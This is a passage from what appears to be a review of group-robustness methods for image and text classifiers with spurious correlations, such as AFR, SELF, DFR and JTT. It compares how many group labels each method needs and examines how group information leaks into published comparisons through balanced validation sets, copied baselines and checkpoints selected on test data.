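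The total number of labels is a poor measure of how much information a method has. In one experiment, Nguyen and colleagues took the labels for refitting from the training set and used the full validation set for selection. Refitting on a tenth of the Waterbirds training set, about 480 photographs with five or six waterbirds on land, gave a worst-group accuracy of 83.5%. Refitting on 60 photographs from the validation set, including seven waterbirds on land, gave 87.8%. They could not run the experiment with a twentieth of the Waterbirds training set, because the sample might contain no examples of a minority group. On CelebA, a twentieth of the training set still contains about 69 blond men, and their method, CROIS, reached 88.9%, slightly above the 88.3% that group DRO reached with all the training labels.

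LaBonte and colleagues varied the number of minority examples directly. They began with groups of equal size, then replaced minority examples with majority examples from the same class, keeping the total constant. At each step, they refitted the last layer with balanced classes. The Waterbirds counts in the table follow from their rule for building the set.

| Minority examples kept | Waterbirds, per minority group | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, blond men | CelebA, worst group |
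|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | about 1 | 53.5% | about 2 | 61.1% |
| 12.5% | about 4 | 63.1% | about 12 | 72.0% |
| 25% | about 8 | 73.6% | 23 | 78.2% |
| 50% | about 17 | 83.2% | 46 | 83.7% |
| 100% | about 33 | 90.4% | 92 | 88.7% |
| ERM | – | 72.4% | – | 44.1% |

On Waterbirds, retraining with about one example from each minority group was 19 points worse than no retraining, and it took about eight examples from each to match ERM. On CelebA, two examples of blond men were enough for a gain of 17 points, because balancing the classes helps a lot there. On the text datasets, the number of minority examples changed the result by only about one point.

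LaBonte and colleagues write that the first 25% of the minority examples brings, on average, 67% of the gain over ERM. In their detailed results, however, the first 25% brings 56% of the gain, and it takes 37.5% of the examples to reach 67%. On their poster, they write that about a third of the examples brings 67% of the gain, which fits the detailed results better.

CROIS did much better than this with a similar number of waterbirds on land, probably because it uses the labels differently. LaBonte and colleagues balanced only the classes in this experiment, so the few minority examples had little weight. CROIS refits with group DRO, which can give those examples far more weight.

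### Automatic feature reweighting with five labels

AFR infers which examples need more weight from the predictions of an ordinary network:

1. Train a network with ERM on 80% of the training set, until it fits these examples.
2. Run the other 20% through the network and record $\hat p_i$, the probability it gives to the right class of each example.
3. Give each of these examples a weight that grows as $\hat p_i$ falls.
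4. Refit the last layer on the weighted examples, with a penalty for moving far from its original weights.

The weights and the loss are

$$\mu_i=\frac{\beta_{y_i}e^{-\gamma\hat p_i}}{\sum_j\beta_{y_j}e^{-\gamma\hat p_j}},\qquad L(\phi)=\sum_i\mu_i\,\ell(x_i,y_i;\phi)+\lambda\lVert\phi-\hat\phi\rVert_2^2 .$$

Here $\phi$ stands for the parameters of the last layer, $\hat\phi$ for their values after ERM, and $\beta_y$ is one divided by the number of examples in class $y$. With $\gamma=0$, AFR only balances the classes. With $\gamma=4$, an example whose correct class got a probability of 5% has about 37 times the weight of an example from the same class whose correct class got 95%.

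Unlike JTT, AFR doesn't have to stop training its first network early. The network never trains on the examples that AFR reweights, so it still makes mistakes on those from minority groups. On Waterbirds, $\gamma=4.4$ gave the four groups 23%, 15%, 31% and 31% of the total weight, not far from a quarter each.

Qiu and colleagues compared AFR and DFR using small parts of the labelled validation set. AFR used the labels to choose $\gamma$ and $\lambda$, and DFR used them to fit its last layer. They did nine runs at each size, pairing each of three trained networks with each of three random samples of the labels. With five labelled Waterbirds photographs, AFR improved nearly as much as it did with the full set, while DFR overfitted and did worse than ERM. AFR was clearly ahead with few labels on three of four datasets, but DFR overtook it on CelebA as labels became plentiful.

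Five labels contain very little information about worst-group accuracy. If Qiu and colleagues drew them at random, 56% of samples would contain no waterbird on land, and 89% would miss at least one of the four groups. A sample this small can't rank the 165 combinations of $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ in the Waterbirds search, so the result means that almost any of them would have done well.

Other experiments by Qiu and colleagues support this explanation. With no penalty, AFR came close to its best worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds at $\gamma=6$, then declined slightly and levelled off as $\gamma$ rose to 30. They attribute this to the effective number of examples, $1/\sum_i\mu_i^2$, which falls steeply at first as $\gamma$ rises and then stabilises. Once $\gamma$ is large, nearly all the weight is on the same few badly predicted examples, and raising $\gamma$ further changes little. Removing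 the penalty lowered worst-group accuracy by 0.3 points on Waterbirds and 0.7 on CelebA, and removing early stopping lowered it by 0.5 and 2.0 points respectively.

But the search only covered values that suit the dataset. It ran from 4 to 20 for Waterbirds, from 1 to 3 for CelebA, and from 100 to 100,000 for MultiNLI. Qiu and colleagues also ran AFR at fixed values of $\gamma$, for 100 steps and without the penalty:

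| $\gamma$ | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.3% | 75.9% |
| 2 | 76.2% | 81.1% |
| 4 | 84.4% | 72.1% |
| 8 | 84.1% | 61.0% |
| ERM | 72.6% | 47.2% |

Setting $\gamma=8$ is nearly the best of these choices on Waterbirds but the worst on CelebA, where it scores 20 points below $\gamma=2$. A developer with a new dataset wouldn't know which range to search, and five labels would be too few to find it. Elsewhere, Qiu and colleagues describe AFR's accuracy on CelebA as almost constant across values of $\gamma$, perhaps because those runs could stop at a better point than 100 steps.

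They also turned off early stopping on Waterbirds and CelebA whenever they used only part of the validation set, because it tended to end training too soon. This is sensible for anyone with few labels, but they made this choice after seeing that it improved performance.

On CelebA, more validation labels would only help AFR choose among imperfect weightings, whereas DFR can use them to fit the last layer to blond men directly. AFR gives too much weight to blond women, who are also often misclassified and far outnumber blond men. Refitting the last layer on the same data with true group-balanced weights reached about 86%, compared with AFR's 82.0%. Qiu and colleagues also trained a small network to find better weights from the class labels and the first network's predictions, but it could not balance the groups either.

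### Selective last-layer finetuning with one per cent of the labels

SELF also looks for useful examples without group labels, but it compares two networks instead of looking for mistakes. The version that did best overall works as follows:

1. Train a network with ERM and save a copy from early in training.
2. Run half of the validation set through both networks, without using any labels.
3. Select the $n$ examples on which their predictions differ most, and ask a person for the class of each.
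4. Continue training the last layer of the final network on these examples, with balanced classes.
5. Choose $n$, the learning rate and the early copy by worst-group accuracy on the other half of the validation set.

SELF measures the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_c p_c\log(p_c/q_c)$, where $p_c$ and $q_c$ are the probabilities the two networks assign to class $c$.

LaBonte and colleagues prove in a simplified model that the networks should disagree most on minority examples. Suppose that both networks compute the same features and differ only in how much weight they give to the real feature and to the spurious one, with the two weights adding up to the same total. On a majority example, both features point to the right class, with strengths $c$ and $d$. On a minority example, the spurious feature points the other way. If the weights on the spurious feature are $\beta_1$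 and $\beta_2$, the outputs of the two networks differ by

$$|\beta_1-\beta_2|\cdot|c-d|\ \text{ on the majority example},\qquad |\beta_1-\beta_2|\cdot(c+d)\ \text{ on the minority example}.$$

With $c=1$ and $d=0.8$, the disagreement on the minority example is nine times as large. The result holds whichever network relies more on the spurious feature. JTT, by contrast, works only if its early network does badly on the minority groups. In LaBonte and colleagues' runs on CivilComments, worst-group accuracy fell during training, so the early network did better on the worst group than the later one.

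On real data, the enrichment was often modest. On CelebA, blond men made up 1% of the held-out examples and 2% of the selected ones. SELF still reached 83.9%, compared with 73.7% when LaBonte and colleagues refitted the last layer on the whole held-out half. Selecting the examples at random gave 80.2%, although the results varied by several points between runs. Much of SELF's gain on CelebA may therefore come from adjusting the last layer slightly instead of refitting it.

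To test how much SELF depends on its labelled half, LaBonte and colleagues reduced the group labels to as little as 1%, which is 6 photographs on Waterbirds and 99 on CelebA, with three runs at each size. SELF still performed well, and DFR lost more accuracy when fitting its last layer to equally few labels. A random sample of 99 CelebA faces contains about one blond man on average, and none 40% of the time. As with AFR, there were hardly enough labels to rank the candidates, of which SELF has 27 (three values each for $n$, the learning rate and the early copy).

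Besides group labels, SELF needs class labels for the examples it selects. The search allowed 20, 100 or 500 of these examples. Labelling only the selected examples saves no work for a developer whose validation set already has class labels, but one who starts with unlabelled data might need only a few dozen class and group labels.

### Retraining with class labels alone

LaBonte and colleagues also tried the simplest way to avoid group labels. They refit the last layer on class-balanced held-out data with fixed, standard settings, so they needed no group labels even for model selection. On average over four datasets, this reached 94% of the worst-group accuracy of their own version of DFR, compared with 76% without class balancing.

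| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments (four groups) | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-balanced ERM | 81.9% | 67.2% | 61.4% | 69.2% |
| Last-layer retraining, classes not balanced | 88.0% | 41.9% | 57.6% | 64.6% |
| Last-layer retraining, classes balanced | 92.6% | 73.7% | 80.4% | 64.7% |
| SELF | 93.0% | 83.9% | 79.1% | 70.7% |
| DFR, as run by LaBonte and colleagues | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.8% | 70.8% |

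The 94% figure is an average over datasets with very different results. Group labels added only 1.4 points on CivilComments but 13.3 on CelebA. On MultiNLI, whose classes are already balanced, retraining the last layer did worse than class-balanced ERM on all of the data.

The 92.6% on Waterbirds is largely due to the balanced backgrounds in its validation set. Retraining on that set reached 88.0% even without balanced classes. When LaBonte and colleagues instead held out 5% of the training set, class-balanced retraining gave 72.4%, no better than the 72.6% from class-balanced ERM on the whole training set. The best of four ways of splitting the data gave 77.4%. Class-balanced retraining on a held-out 5% raised CelebA from 66.3% to 74.1% and CivilComments from 60.2% to 80.7%, so its benefit on those datasets doesn't depend on a specially balanced validation set. It lowered MultiNLI from 67.4%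 to 64.4%, which LaBonte and colleagues suggest happened because the network still needed the held-out data for ordinary training.

### When a few labels are enough

One reason a method can do well with few labels is that nearly every setting in its search gives a good result, so a poor choice lowers accuracy only slightly. This is true of AFR and SELF. If a developer picked one of AFR's four fixed values of $\gamma$ at random, worst-group accuracy on CelebA would average 72.5%. That is 25 points above ERM, or nearly three quarters of AFR's gain with the full labelled validation set. The JTT settings that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tried averaged only about 6 points above ERM on CelebA.

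Few labels are also enough when the settings differ enormously, because even a rough measurement can identify the bad ones. JTT's settings on Waterbirds range from useless to good, and about 13 waterbirds on land were enough to avoid the useless ones. The expected loss is greatest when the difference is intermediate. With seven examples and two settings near 86%, it peaks at about 3 points, when the settings differ by about 14 points. A larger search can lose more, because it includes more mediocre settings that might score well by luck.

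The number of bad settings in a search matters more than the total number. AFR's 165 combinations did no harm with five labels because most of them worked. But the 2026 reproducibility study described earlier found that, with other methods, a large search over few minority examples could select a strongly biased model. A short list of settings is safer mainly because it contains fewer bad ones that could be selected by luck.

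Methods that fit a model to the labels, such as DFR, need enough minority examples to determine the last layer. CROIS worked with only seven waterbirds on land when it used a very strong penalty, and the optimal-transport method of 2026 needed about that many labels in total. Five labels usually miss at least one of the four groups, and even when they cover them all, they are far too few for DFR to determine the weights of 2,048 features.

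A developer can partly check how sensitive a method is to its settings before labelling any groups. If two settings give the same prediction on every validation example, they have the same accuracy on every group. Small differences are harder to interpret because they may be concentrated in one group. If two CelebA models disagree on 1% of the blond faces, and all of those faces are men's, they disagree on about 17% of the blond men.

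*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) tries to rule out some bad results by restricting what the method can upweight. Like CVaR DRO, it trains a model against an adversary that puts more weight on examples with a high loss. But the adversary can only use weightings that are simple to describe:

$$\min_h\ \max_{w\in\mathcal W(\gamma)}\ \mathbb E\bigl[w(x,y)\,\ell(h(x),y)\bigr].$$

The set $\mathcal W(\gamma)$ contains weightings that differ from a fixed starting point by at most $\gamma$, measured in information. In practice, the adversary is a very small network or a linear layer with a penalty. It can pick out waterbirds on land, which share a background, but not scattered mislabelled photographs, which CVaR DRO and JTT tend to upweight. This makes the method less sensitive to label noise, provided that members of each minority group share a simple feature. Someone still has to choose $\gamma$.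 If it is too loose, the adversary can pick out mislabelled examples again, and if it is too tight, the adversary can't pick out the minority group.

These counts all come from datasets with few groups. Qiu and colleagues expect AFR to need more labels as the number of groups grows, because each group's accuracy has to be estimated. At seven examples per group, the four groups of Waterbirds would need at least 28 labels, and a dataset with eight classes and eight spurious attributes would have 64 groups and need at least 448. These minimums assume that annotators can find every rare example without searching.

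## How group information reaches comparisons unannounced

Qiu and colleagues' count of five labels for AFR leaves out whatever they already knew when they chose its search ranges. Many published comparisons have a similar gap. A result listed as free of group labels can still depend on them through the make-up of the validation set, a figure copied from another paper, a range of settings that someone else found using group labels, or a checkpoint picked on the test set.

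### The balanced validation set of Waterbirds

Average accuracy normally hides performance on minority groups because they are rare, but they are not rare in the official Waterbirds validation set. It has 467 landbirds on land, 466 landbirds on water and 133 waterbirds on each background, so half of its 1,199 photographs break the usual link between bird and background, compared with 5% of the training set. A classifier that used only the background would score 50% on the validation set and 95% on the training set. A developer who selects models by average accuracy on this validation set never looks at a group label, but the set's makers used the backgrounds to build it, so the average still carries group information.

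Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues remove this leak by weighting each validation photograph according to how common its group is in training. If group $g$ has $n_g$ of the $n$ training examples and $m_g$ of the $m$ validation examples, the weight is

$$w_g=\frac{n_g/n}{m_g/m}.$$

A waterbird on land gets a weight of about 0.11, and a landbird on land gets about 1.87. The weighted average estimates accuracy on data that resemble the training set. The table gives both averages for the three models from the invented example in the first section.

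| Model | Worst-group accuracy | Plain average, official validation set | Reweighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 83.5% | **96.8%** |
| B | 70% | 88.2% | 94.8% |
| C | **86%** | **89.2%** | 90.6% |

Selecting by the plain average gives the most robust model, while reweighting the average gives the least robust. Reweighting requires the group label of every validation photograph, so it suits researchers who want to simulate a developer without labels. Discarding photographs until the proportions match would also work, but it would leave only about 600 photographs, including seven of waterbirds on land.

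Like ClassDiff, other measures based on class labels benefit from the balanced set. Balanced accuracy over the two classes, for instance, is nearly the mean of the four group accuracies:

$$\frac12\sum_{c}\text{Acc}_c\ \approx\ \frac14\sum_{g}\text{Acc}_g.$$

This affects a comparison in *Rank2Replace* by Feng, Liao and Lin (2026). Their method splits each image into parts, has a vision-language model rank the parts by relevance to the task, and swaps the less relevant ones between images during training. They select every model by the sum of balanced accuracy and macro F1 (a class-averaged score that combines precision and recall). They use the official Waterbirds split and select models without reweighting, so balanced accuracy, which is half of this nominally group-free score, is almost exactly the mean group accuracy.

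However, the balanced set probably does not explain the method's advantage. The method's worst-group accuracy was 26.0 points higher than ordinary training's on Waterbirds and 25.2 points higher on MetaShift, where the validation set was split off from the training data.

*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* describes the Waterbirds validation images as having the same bias as the training images, but the official validation split does not. It contains about 600 photographs that break the correlation, compared with about 60 if it had the training proportions. The method looks for concepts behind a network's mistakes, so if the experiments used the official split, it had many more useful mistakes to work with than the description implies.

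### The many accuracies of ordinary training

ERM is the baseline in nearly every comparison, but its reported worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds ranges from 44.9% to 86.7%.

| Experiment | ERM, worst group | How the researchers chose the model |
|---|---|---|
| Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues | 44.9% | Reweighted average accuracy, smaller network (ResNet-18) |
| *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* | 45.9% | Fixed schedule of 100 epochs, ResNet-18 |
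| Sagawa and colleagues | 60.0% | Standard settings |
| Gourabathina and colleagues | 69.1% | Worst-class accuracy |
| Liu and colleagues | 72.6% | Group labels, three pairs of learning rate and penalty |
| Idrissi and colleagues | 85.5% | Group labels, 50 random combinations |
| Bardenhagen and colleagues | 86.7% | Group labels |

The 42-point range is wider than the largest gain Liu and colleagues reported for JTT over ERM, 34 points on CelebA. Taking a method's accuracy from one paper and its baseline from another can therefore change whether the method appears to beat the baseline. For instance, TAB's accuracy of 55.9% is 11 points above ERM in its own experiment but 17 points below the ERM figure in the JTT paper.

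Later researchers have copied that figure without saying that it comes from a model tuned with group labels. In their main table, Tsirigotis and colleagues list ERM at 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA among the methods that use no group labels for training or validation. The average accuracies they list for ERM, 97.3% and 95.6%, also match the JTT paper, so the figures almost certainly come from there.

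The same table has a second ERM row, marked as label-tuned, with 86.7% and 77.8%. Both rows come from label-tuned models, so the differences of 14 and 31 points must have other causes, such as how many settings each team tried, though a reader would naturally attribute them to validation labels.

The error makes uLA look less impressive than it should, because a baseline tuned without group labels would probably have scored lower, perhaps close to the 60.0% and 41.1% that Sagawa and colleagues obtained with standard settings. The table also attributes Waterbirds scores of 75.2% for LfF and 86.0% for JTT to the JTT paper, but the paper's text gives 78.0% and 86.7%. The table's figures may come from a different version of the paper.

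### MaskTune at 86.4% and at 35.7%

Copying also made MaskTune look more effective. Tsirigotis and colleagues list it at 86.4% on Waterbirds, 13.8 points above the ERM figure in the same part of the table. But the 86.4% comes from the corrected version of the dataset, on which the gain over ERM was only 5.6 points. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues ran MaskTune themselves, it reached 35.7%, 9.2 points below ERM.

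Several differences could contribute to the gap of 51 points between the two MaskTune results:

- The original experiment used corrected images, and the rerun used the standard ones.
- The original network was larger than the ResNet-18 in the rerun.
- The designers fixed the masking threshold in advance, whereas the rerun selected it by reweighted average accuracy.
- The rerun took its learning rate and $\ell_2$ penalty from the search for ERM.

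The choice of threshold accounts for at most 19 points of the gap, since the best threshold in the rerun reached about 54%. Most of the gap probably arises before MaskTune is applied, because the ERM network it starts from was 36 points worse in the rerun.

### Inherited settings and unequal searches

Researchers who rerun every method instead of copying published results still need a list of hyperparameter values to try. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues avoided reusing published hyperparameters because earlier researchers may have selected them using group labels, but they based their lists of candidate values on those in each method's original paper. A range chosen using group labels carries some of the same information as a single value chosen that way, though less precisely.

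On Waterbirds, a JTT setting drawn at random from the paper's list did better on average than the selected ERM model. Part of that advantage may come from the method and part from earlier work on which values suit the dataset, but the experiment cannot separate the two. A developer with new data would not have a list informed by such work.

Fixed settings can also conceal the use of group information. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* presents its method as free of bias labels, and applying the method requires only class labels. But to set it up for Waterbirds, the experimenters used masks that separate the bird from the background. They compared patch sizes and numbers of concepts by how well the resulting concepts matched the background, then set the bias-score threshold at 0.55 because concepts above it reliably showed background. They reused the Waterbirds settings on CelebA, so the 10-point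 gain there is a fairer test of the method than the 18-point gain on Waterbirds.

The number of settings tried matters, as well as their source. Feng and colleagues tried 36 method-specific settings for JTT, six for group DRO and one for their own method. Suppose two methods' settings have the same mean worst-group accuracy and vary normally with a standard deviation of 8 points, and that selection always finds the best setting. The best of six would be about 10 points above the mean, and the best of 36 about 17. A seven-point lead could therefore come entirely from trying more settings.

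In this comparison the inequality puts the researchers' own method at a disadvantage. But they trained every method in the main comparison with the same learning rate and no weight decay, although group DRO needed a strong penalty to work in the 2019 experiments. To check whether this affected the results, they tried nine combinations of learning rate and weight decay for group DRO, DFR and a third method. None beat their own method's default settings on average across the datasets.

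### Checkpoints chosen on test data

Group information enters most directly through the test set. *BiasEdit* (Seo, Park and colleagues, 2026) identifies three earlier papers that chose the final model by its accuracy on test images that break the spurious correlation. Their methods are DFA, which swaps features between images, SelecMix, which blends pairs of images, and BE, which extends LfF. Selecting a model this way requires group labels for the test set, even if the method uses no others.

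Seo and colleagues trained these methods and several others on data in which every example follows the correlation. They evaluated each method at the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on a validation set split off from the training data, and again at the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on the test images that break the correlation. Each cell gives Waterbirds test accuracy, first on birds against the unusual background and then on birds against the usual one.

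| Method | Checkpoint chosen on validation data | Checkpoint chosen on test data |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 21.7% / 95.1% | 34.2% / 93.7% |
| LfF | 39.9% / 83.5% | 71.6% / 63.6% |
| DFA | 38.0% / 90.5% | 72.4% / 51.7% |
| LfF with BE | 63.1% / 48.4% | 75.0% / 38.2% |
| SelecMix | 54.7% / 84.2% | 83.7% / 27.9% |
| BiasEdit | 58.3% / 91.5% | 69.0% / 83.1% |

Choosing on test data adds 29 points to SelecMix's accuracy on unusual backgrounds and 34 to DFA's. It also changes the ranking, moving SelecMix from third to first and BiasEdit from second to fifth. Even ERM gains 12 points, with no change to its training. Sampling error can't explain gains this large, because the standard test set has 2,897 photographs with unusual backgrounds, which puts the standard error below one point. Accuracy on these photographs really fluctuates during training, and choosing on test data selects a peak.

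The checkpoint at the peak can still be a poor model. SelecMix's chosen checkpoint correctly classifies only 27.9% of the birds on their usual background, so it tends to predict the kind of bird that doesn't usually appear there. Its mean accuracy over the two kinds of photograph is 55.8%, compared with 50% for guessing. Worst-group accuracy would reveal this failure, but Seo and colleagues note that, for some datasets, earlier papers reported accuracy only on the images that break the correlation.

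These differences are probably larger than usual, because the training and validation data have no counterexamples and validation accuracy therefore contains no information about the minority groups. Seo and colleagues also used one learning rate for all methods on Waterbirds, so the baselines might have done better with proper tuning. The comparison between the two checkpoints is more reliable than the ranking of methods in either column.

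### Earlier critiques of evaluation

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020) made a parallel argument about domain generalisation, which means training on data from several environments, such as photographs and sketches, and testing on one absent from training. They argued that an algorithm for this problem is incomplete without a rule for model selection, and that researchers who select models on data from the test environment should say so. In their experiments, carefully tuned ERM performed about as well as the specialised algorithms.

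The parallel with domain generalisation is limited because developers there have no data from the test environment, whereas in group robustness the validation set usually contains the minority examples and lacks only their group labels. Worst-class accuracy and pseudo-groups can therefore recover some of the missing information, which would be much harder without the examples.

In *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques* (2021), Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan compared seven bias mitigation methods using the same network and the same policy for choosing hyperparameters, and varied the distribution of the tuning data. The methods were highly sensitive to that distribution. The balanced Waterbirds validation set is one case of this general problem, since changing the mix of groups in a tuning set can alter a result as much as changing the method.

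Tsirigotis and colleagues built a benchmark in which group labels on the validation set cannot help any method with selection, because the validation set lacks the same groups as the training set. A network must recognise the shape of an object held by a robotic arm. In the training and validation sets, each shape appears in only some of six colours, while the test set contains every combination.

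With three colours per shape, a network that was right on every familiar combination and wrong on all the others would score 50%. ERM reached 47.7%, JTT 48.9% and group DRO 46.0%. uLA reached 80.5%, which its designers attribute to self-supervised pretraining. The benchmark removes the advantage of labelled tuning, but it also has none of the rare training examples that JTT and group DRO work by upweighting, so the result does not show how they would perform on Waterbirds without labelled tuning.

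### Comparisons published in 2026

The benchmark by Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, takes tuning seriously and is open about its use of group labels. They show that using the same fixed hyperparameters for every method and dataset can make a comparison unfair, and that the optimiser and its learning rate matter more than batch size or weight decay. For ERM, they choose the model closest to an ideal point at which every group has the best accuracy that any candidate achieved:

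$$\text{distance}(f)=\sqrt{\sum_a\bigl(u_a-\text{Acc}_a(f)\bigr)^2},\qquad u_a=\max_{f'}\text{Acc}_a(f').$$

For every other method, they look for models that beat this ERM model on both groups and choose the one with the smallest gap between groups. If none does, they accept a model that narrows the gap but performs worse on the better-off group. Across seven image datasets, most mitigation methods did not clearly improve on well-tuned ERM, while data augmentation often improved both fairness and accuracy.

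Every choice uses group accuracies, so this finding applies to developers who have group labels. ERM and the other methods also follow different selection rules, so a mitigation method may be represented by a model that has a small gap but is not its most accurate. The groups are also defined by the sensitive attribute alone, so their accuracies can hide errors on one class. On Waterbirds' balanced validation set, model A from the invented example would score 88% on land backgrounds and 79% on water backgrounds, although it misclassifies half of the waterbirds on land.

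Feng and colleagues report several things that papers often leave out. They print the search space for each method, use the same selection score for all of them and never select on test accuracy. They also state where each baseline's group information comes from. By default, a vision-language model predicts the labels for backgrounds or other environments, and they repeat the comparison with true labels and with 10% to 50% of the labels wrong. With true labels, the best baseline reached 62.5% accuracy on the worst group, averaged over four datasets, compared with 65.3% for their method, so errors in the predicted labels do not explain its lead.

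But "without environment labels" leaves out another source of help. People wrote a task description and relevance criteria for each dataset, specifying what the vision-language model should look for in an image. These instructions are not group labels, and any developer could write them for a new task. Still, instructions that identify a bird as relevant and a forest as irrelevant provide much of the information that a background label would.

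### What a fair table states

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues' 2024 overview of earlier methods has separate columns for group labels in training, group labels in validation, and method-specific hyperparameters. It lists LfF as needing validation labels. The yes-or-no entries still hide large differences, because 60 labels and 20,000 labels both count as "yes".

A fair comparison table reports the number of labels, the number of settings tried, and the result with and without group-labelled selection. Idrissi and colleagues' 2021 experiments provide nearly all of this information. The table shows some of their results in this format, with worst-group accuracy averaged over Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments. The labels for tuning apply only to the last column.

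| Method | Group labels for training | Group labels for tuning | Settings tried per dataset | Selected by average accuracy | Selected with group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0 | 148,708 | 50 | 57.9% | 73.5% |
| JTT | 0 | 148,708 | 50 | 54.4% | 74.1% |
| Class reweighting | 0 | 148,708 | 50 | 63.1% | 76.2% |
| Group DRO | 642,778 | 148,708 | 50 | 65.6% | 80.5% |

When methods have different numbers of settings, researchers can correct for it without training anything new. Rank a method's $n$ settings by validation score, from worst to best, and let $t_i$ be the test accuracy of the setting in position $i$. If a developer had tried only $k$ of the settings, drawn at random, the expected test accuracy of the selected one would be

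$$\sum_{i=k}^{n}\frac{\binom{i-1}{k-1}}{\binom{n}{k}}\;t_i.$$

The fraction is the probability that setting $i$ is the best of the $k$ drawn. Researchers who tried 36 settings for JTT could use this formula to report the result they would have expected from six, and compare it with the result from the six they tried for group DRO.

The notes to such a table should also include the mix of groups in the validation set, whether the researchers reweighted that set before computing average accuracy, and whether the search ranges come from earlier work that used group labels.

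## Groups that nobody has labelled

Even a complete comparison table covers only the groups that someone has defined. Liu and colleagues conceded that developers must know the spurious attribute before they can label it. Group-free selection avoids the labelling but needs assumptions about how an unknown attribute shows up in the data.

### An attribute nobody had noticed

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, found an unlabelled spurious attribute in ImageNet, the photograph dataset used to pretrain most of the networks in this literature. Many of its training photographs of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters, probably because they come from the websites of carton factories. To test whether networks rely on the watermark, the researchers added a similar one to every validation photograph. A standard ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%,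 while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. Every one of the 19 models tested lost accuracy, by an average of 10.7 points.

None of the carton photographs in ImageNet's validation set has the watermark, so annotators who labelled the whole set for watermarks would have found no watermarked cartons to compare with the others. ResNet-50 was right on only 48% of the validation cartons, a clue available from the class labels alone. But low accuracy on a class doesn't identify the cause, and some of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are hard.

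### Labels for one attribute out of two

Li and colleagues also built UrbanCars, a dataset with two known spurious attributes, the background and an added object. Each picture shows a car from an urban class (such as sedans) or a country class (such as pickup trucks), pasted onto an urban or country background beside an urban or country object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The background matches the class in 95% of the training pictures, and so does the object, independently of the background. Only 20 of the 8,000 training pictures have both a mismatched background and a mismatched object.

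The table gives accuracy on three kinds of test picture, calculated from the average accuracies and gaps in the supplement to *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. JTT's first network trained for one or two epochs.

| Method | Unusual background only | Unusual object only | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| JTT, one epoch | 87.8% | 82.6% | 58.3% |
| JTT, two epochs | 71.3% | 89.3% | 42.5% |
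| Last Layer Ensemble | 94.6% | 94.0% | 90.8% |

With one epoch, JTT relies less on the background than ERM does and more on the object, but with two epochs this reverses. Li and colleagues call this a Whac-A-Mole dilemma because reducing reliance on one attribute increases reliance on the other. It occurred even though they used labels for both attributes to decide when to stop training each model. Their method, Last Layer Ensemble, avoids the problem by training on images with altered backgrounds and objects, but users must know both attributes in advance.

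The same figures show what happens if a developer labels only one attribute. Suppose the validation set has the same proportions as the training set, so that 95% of the pictures with an unusual background have a usual object, and vice versa. The developer would then see these accuracies on the pictures where the labelled attribute is unusual:

| Method | Only backgrounds labelled | Only objects labelled |
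|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.6% | 83.5% |
| JTT, one epoch | **86.3%** | 81.4% |
| JTT, two epochs | 69.9% | **87.0%** |

A developer with background labels would choose the one-epoch model, but one who had labelled only the objects would choose the two-epoch model. That model is 11 points worse than ERM on unusual backgrounds, and the validation score would not show the gap.

The official UrbanCars validation set hides this problem because all its groups are equally large. Half of its pictures with an unusual object also have an unusual background, so selection with either kind of label would lead to the one-epoch model. As with Waterbirds, the balanced set contains information that an ordinary validation set would lack.

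### How the worst group can improve while others get worse

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains the pattern with a simple linear model. The real feature and each spurious attribute $j$ have strengths $s_{\text{real}}$ and $s_j$, which measure how much they contribute to the prediction. Training can neutralise an attribute by showing the network edited pictures in which that attribute varies at random. Let $U$ be the set of attributes that training has not neutralised, and let $d_j$ be $+1$ if attribute $j$ points to the right class in a given group and $-1$ if it points to the wrong one. The classifier is right on that group exactly when

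$$\text{score}=s_{\text{real}}+\sum_{j\in U}d_j\,s_j>0.$$

For example, suppose the bird has strength 3, the background 4 and a watermark 2. A bird on the wrong background with the usual watermark scores $3-4+2=1$, so the classifier gets it right. Neutralising the watermark lowers that score to $-1$, and the classifier gets it wrong. The score for the group where both the background and the watermark mislead rises from $-3$ to $-1$. Neutralising an attribute never lowers the smallest score, so worst-group accuracy over all the groups cannot fall in this model, though particular groups can get worse.

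Alavi tested the prediction on a version of Waterbirds with a watermark that matches the class 90% of the time. Neutralising the watermark raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 85.8%, but it lowered accuracy on birds where only the background was unusual from 91.9% to 86.2%. This loss would barely show in a validation set labelled only for watermarks. If 5% of the birds with the usual watermark had an unusual background, the loss would lower that watermark group's average accuracy by about 0.3 points.

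The losses were much larger with more unknown attributes. In another experiment, Alavi added eight artificial attributes to pictures of cats and dogs and neutralised four of them. Accuracy on groups where only the other four were misleading fell by an average of 42 points. This is close to a worst case, because the attributes were artificial and the real difference between cats and dogs was unusually hard for the network to learn.

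A 2024 survey, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, warns that the usual evaluation shows only whether a model avoids known shortcuts (spurious attributes a model may rely on). It is still unclear how several shortcuts interact. *MiMu* (2025), which proposes a way to reduce reliance on several shortcuts at once, suggests that adding a weak shortcut can sometimes make a model rely less on a strong one.

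### Why data alone cannot identify the spurious attribute

Alavi cites *ZIN* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) for the result that an algorithm cannot, in general, find an unknown spurious attribute from the training data without further information. This is because two causal models can produce the same training data but differ in which feature is stable.

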